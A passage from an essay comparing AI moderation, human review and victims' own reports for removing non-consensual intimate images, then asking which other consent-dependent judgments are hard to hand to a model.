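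| He adds a vengeful caption | The model removes it | A reviewer removes it after a delay | It stays up until she finds it |
| She reports it, and he says she agreed | The result depends on how the model weighs the two statements | The result depends on whom the reviewer believes | The service removes it |
| A rival reports a performer's own picture in her name | The model may remove it | A reviewer who sees the verified account may keep it up | The service removes it unless it checks who sent the request |
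| Someone reposts a picture that the woman has already reported | The model may judge it afresh and keep it up | The model may never send it to a reviewer | Software finds it if the hashes match |

Letting a model decide is the fastest option, and it works best when the evidence appears alongside the picture. It fails worst in the third case, where the model can override a woman's refusal. Adding a human reviewer helps if the reviewer sees more than the model does, but not with pictures the model never selects for review. Meta says people will continue to play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. This is sensible, because those decisions concern what someone did, and a mistake can ruin an innocent person.

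Relying on the depicted person's word gives the decision to the person entitled to make it, but leaves her with much of the work, starting with finding the picture. In the podcast by DiResta and colleagues, Redmiles calls this search a big problem for AI-generated images, and notes that some sites exist to host such material and their operators have no interest in removing it. Redmiles also says that when activists report sex workers' pictures in large numbers, other signals typically let a platform recognise the campaign. A platform that acts on every request without checking those signals will remove the pictures the activists reported.

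Meta's new AI support assistant can report problematic content for users. Sophie Mortimer, who manages the British Revenge Porn Helpline, warned in a panel discussion that people whose abusers used AI may not want to deal with AI when they seek help. Her organisation worked on an AI support tool but decided the benefits did not outweigh the risks, according to dig.watch's *WS #2 Bridging Gaps* (2024).

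The best arrangement relies first on the depicted person's word and uses the other two methods where that fails. A model can hide a picture with a vengeful caption before the woman knows about it, as long as any answer she later gives overrides the model's. Human moderators can investigate disputed identities and decide on penalties. This arrangement would still miss the picture in the first row, and no division of work between models and moderators can fix that, because the only evidence is what she and her ex-partner know.

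### Other judgments that are as hard to delegate

Other contextual judgments are as hard to delegate to a model as judging consent in intimate imagery when they depend on a particular person's permission, that person can change their mind, and the item itself contains little of the evidence. Such judgments are also hard to test, because only that person can reliably label the item. Delegation is even riskier when errors can't be undone.

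Many other judgments have some of these features. Like consent, a copyright licence can't be seen in the film itself, but licences are usually in writing and money can make up for most mistakes. Whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable depends on who is speaking, but no single member of the community can settle the question. A spam filter predicts which messages someone wants to read, but that person can correct its mistakes by checking the spam folder.

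A post that reveals a woman's sexual orientation is harmless if she has told everyone, but a serious breach if she has told only two friends. She may be ready for her colleagues to know next year but not now. The decision about whom to tell would be hers even if a model could interpret the post perfectly and had a great deal of information about her.
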